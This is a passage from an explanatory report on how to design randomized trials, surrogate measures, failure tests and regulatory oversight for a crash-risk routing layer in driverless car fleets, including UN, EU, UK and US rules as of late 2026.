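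These durations are rough. The Minneapolis model may have underestimated crash risk severalfold, and if the true risks were four times as high, the first trial would take six weeks instead of 23. The trial could also take longer, because the table assumes that every ride has a choice of routes. If only half do, the operator should randomize just those, which would double the 23 weeks to 46. Including the other half would dilute the effect and lengthen the trial to about two years.

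In a trial that lasts for years, the cars also keep changing. Software updates reach both groups at once, so the comparison stays fair, but the result averages over many versions of the car, most of which are out of date by the end.

### What surrogate outcomes could save

If hard braking happens 100 times as often as crashes and falls by the same proportion on the safer routes, the first trial in the table would need about 57,000 trips per group when counting hard braking instead of crashes. That is less than two days of rides.

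A trial that relies on braking rates assumes that crashes fall when braking does. If the relationships Google's researchers found by comparing roads also held for a change of route, halving the braking rate would mean about 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and 1.4% fewer in California. Li and colleagues conclude that surrogate measures can rank the severity of encounters but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk. They also find no agreement on which times to collision count as dangerous, except very short ones. An operator should therefore set the threshold before the trial starts, so that it can't later choose the one that makes the layer look best.

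Before a surrogate can replace crashes, researchers have to show that route changes that lower the surrogate also lower crashes by a predictable amount. This requires trials that count both, preferably in several cities, so a surrogate could shorten later trials but not the first. A driverless car's own braking is a risky surrogate, because an update that makes the car brake more gently would reduce the count without making any road safer. Close approaches by other vehicles depend less on the car's software.

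Surrogate measures of crash risk, such as close approaches, are useful in the first trial as an early warning. If close approaches rise sharply on the routes predicted to be safer, the operator can stop the trial within days instead of waiting for crashes.

### Severity, other people and added time

Deaths are too rare for a trial to use them as its measure of safety. Li and colleagues give a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. On trips of 6.6 miles, the length assumed earlier for Minneapolis, that is about one death per 12 million trips. A fleet giving half a million rides a week would need more than 40 years to detect a halving of that rate, even if its death rate were as high as that of human drivers.

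Researchers can estimate the chance of serious injury in each crash from the impact speed and who was hit, then add up the chances. A group with fewer crashes may still have the higher total.

The total must include pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. Under the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a driving system in an emergency may not prioritize the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it. The rule concerns maneuvers, but an operator could sensibly apply it to routes as well.

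Extra traffic on residential streets may also lead to crashes that don't involve the fleet. Assigning individual trips to run with or without the layer can't reveal this effect, because both groups drive through the same altered traffic. The operator could instead switch the layer on and off for the whole fleet on randomly chosen days, much as Google did in its congestion trial, and compare all police-reported crashes on the affected streets between the two sets of days.

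Switching by day would lengthen the fleet's own trial only slightly. At the Minneapolis risk, the fleet would have about 0.64 crashes a day, so most of the variation in the daily count would come from chance. Even if the true risk varied from day to day with a standard deviation of half its average, the trial would need about 16% more trips.

The residential streets are harder to assess. Researchers would need about 950 crashes there to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in crashes. All of Minneapolis had about 6,200 reported crashes a year, so they would have to combine results from many neighborhoods or several cities. In the meantime, the operator can limit the number of cars per hour that the layer adds to each street, and silent running would show whether the limit works.

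Added driving time affects the cost of the trial as well as the value of the layer. If the safest routes took 9.4 minutes longer per trip, sending 5.7 million trips on them would add about 900,000 hours of driving. If most trips had a compromise route as good as the 30-second detour in Minneapolis, a trial would need 8.1 million trips per group but add only about 68,000 hours.

### When the layer fails

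A car can still drive when its crash forecast fails, so it doesn't need to make an emergency stop. The EU rules require a safe stop if a failure prevents the system from driving, but only a safe response to a fault that doesn't significantly affect its driving. For the predictive safety layer, the safe response is to drop the forecast and return to the existing router, which must still apply closures and any limits on where the fleet may go. Engineers can test each kind of failure on recorded data, then during silent running.

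**Stale data.** Every input needs an expiry time and the time of the observation, because a report delayed by an hour would look new if it carried only its arrival time. A lane closure report may go out of date in minutes, while a yearly crash rate stays valid for months. To test this, engineers can replay a day with known closures and freeze the feed for two hours. The layer passes if it stops using each forecast when it expires and no car takes a route based on an expired one.

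If the software reads a missing risk value as zero, Dijkstra's algorithm will favor roads with missing data. The software should instead use a cautious estimate based on similar roads. Engineers can test these estimates by deleting the known scores of many roads, substituting estimates, and recomputing the routes. If traffic shifts toward those roads on balance, the estimates are too low. The test should delete whole classes of road as well as random segments, because real gaps come in clusters. In Oregon, according to the National Academies, some rural roads and roads outside the state system lacked key data.

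**False reports.** A prankster, or a resident who wants less traffic, could report a fake crash. A false reopening is more dangerous than a false closure because it can send a car into a work zone instead of on a detour. The layer can therefore close a road on one credible report but should require stronger evidence to reopen it, such as confirmation from the road agency. Two feeds that copy the same source should count as one. To test the layer, engineers can insert false closures and false reopenings into a recorded feed, then count the diverted trips, the cars sent toward a real closure and the minutes until the layer recovers.

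**Sudden route changes.** Suppose two routes have risks of 5.0 and 5.1 per million, and each new estimate has an independent random error of about 0.2. The route that looks safer would change at almost half of all updates. Letting the car switch only when this reduces the estimated risk by at least 1.0 per million would prevent nearly all of these changes. The car also needs a cutoff before each exit, after which it keeps its route instead of crossing lanes late. To test both rules, engineers can add small errors to the inputs and count route changes per trip. They should also simulate the whole fleet, because cars that all leave one road together may make the other road look riskier and then all switch back.

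After a crash, investigators would need to know which routes the layer compared and which forecasts it used. The EU list of events that a driverless vehicle must record includes collisions, failures and some lane changes, but not changes of route. The operator would therefore have to record the routes and forecasts voluntarily.

### Safety standards

Three industry standards apply at least partly to such a layer. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a model that runs as designed but rates a dangerous road as safe. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including the quality of their training data and their monitoring in use. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed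 by evidence, that an autonomous product is safe enough.

A developer could use all three to organize the tests above, but none sets a crash rate that a route planner must meet or the size of a trial.

### UN, EU, UK and US rules in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations for automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, which fall under separate international agreements (Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* compares them). Manufacturers must show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent human, pass audits of their safety management and keep monitoring the vehicles in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules depend more on safety cases and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as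 explained by a Japanese official quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December. UN News expected the new framework to take effect in about a month, but under a United Nations notice (2026), countries have six months to object to the regulation, starting no earlier than July 28. That fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). By contrast, each country that signed the agreement behind the technical regulation, including the United States, decides how much of it to put into national law and must explain if it cannot do so, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

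Neither UN regulation appears to cover the choice of route. Both concern the dynamic driving task, which excludes route planning according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The EU regulation likewise excludes "selection of destinations and waypoints".

The same crash map could therefore face different rules depending on how the software uses it. Using the map to slow the car before a dangerous bend affects the driving task and falls within the approval, but using it to choose another road probably doesn't. In April 2026 the industry groups OICA and CLEPA asked in *ADS* (2026) for confirmation that the real-time driving functions may use map data. The next amendments may be a chance to settle such questions. Their final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

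Even a rule on the fleet's overall safety could miss a bad route planner. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service. If a fleet has 18% of the human crash risk and a faulty route planner raises that by half, the fleet still has only 27% of the human risk and passes easily. EU rules also cover vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, so a route planner could choose between routes only in a predefined area.

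Europe's smaller fleets would also slow a trial. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the yearly limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type only for automated parking. At Waymo's rate of about 110 rides per car per week, 1,500 cars would take about 16 months to complete the trial listed in the table as taking 23 weeks.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make roads safer overall. The second aim could in principle include harm from badly chosen routes, but the Act sets no test for it. The government has planned to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

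The United States has no finished federal standard for how automated vehicles drive. In July 2026 the government was working on new requirements for their behavior on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). One planned rule on the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda would seek comments on how to assess these vehicles and identify measures to predict and track safety outcomes. Those measures could eventually include route choice, but the rule's summary doesn't mention it. Manufacturers currently certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. Waymo's recalls over closed lanes show that this oversight can affect where cars go, but only after something has gone wrong.

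### How much proof to require

The case for requiring little evidence is reasonable. The layer only chooses among roads that the operator already lets its cars use, and the router it replaces chose by travel time, usually without any proof of safety. If the forecast fails, the car takes its ordinary route. Requiring an 11-year trial for a modest improvement would in practice ban the layer, and passengers would keep taking the more dangerous roads.

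The opposing view is that anyone who claims greater safety must show it in outcomes. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft UN regulation, warned that without independent review a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides what is safe enough. It also argued that crash counts mean little without the miles driven. These comments concern whole driving systems, but they apply more strongly to a route layer, whose entire purpose is to lower risk and whose own predictions are the easiest evidence to produce.

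The first argument is weaker than it looks, because one permitted road can be less safe than another, and a layer with a systematic error could send thousands of cars a day down the less safe one. Showing that a layer does no harm is also not much easier than showing that it helps. If the two routes are equally safe, ruling out a 10% increase in crashes takes about 139 million trips per group at the Minneapolis risk, nearly as many as detecting a 10.8% reduction. Ruling out a 50% increase takes about 5.6 million.

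The evidence required should therefore depend on how far the layer can divert cars and on what the operator claims for it. After the offline, silent and failure tests, an operator could reasonably start with small detours on roads its cars already use every day, and assign those trips at random from the first day. It should not tell passengers that the routes are safer until the crash counts support that claim.
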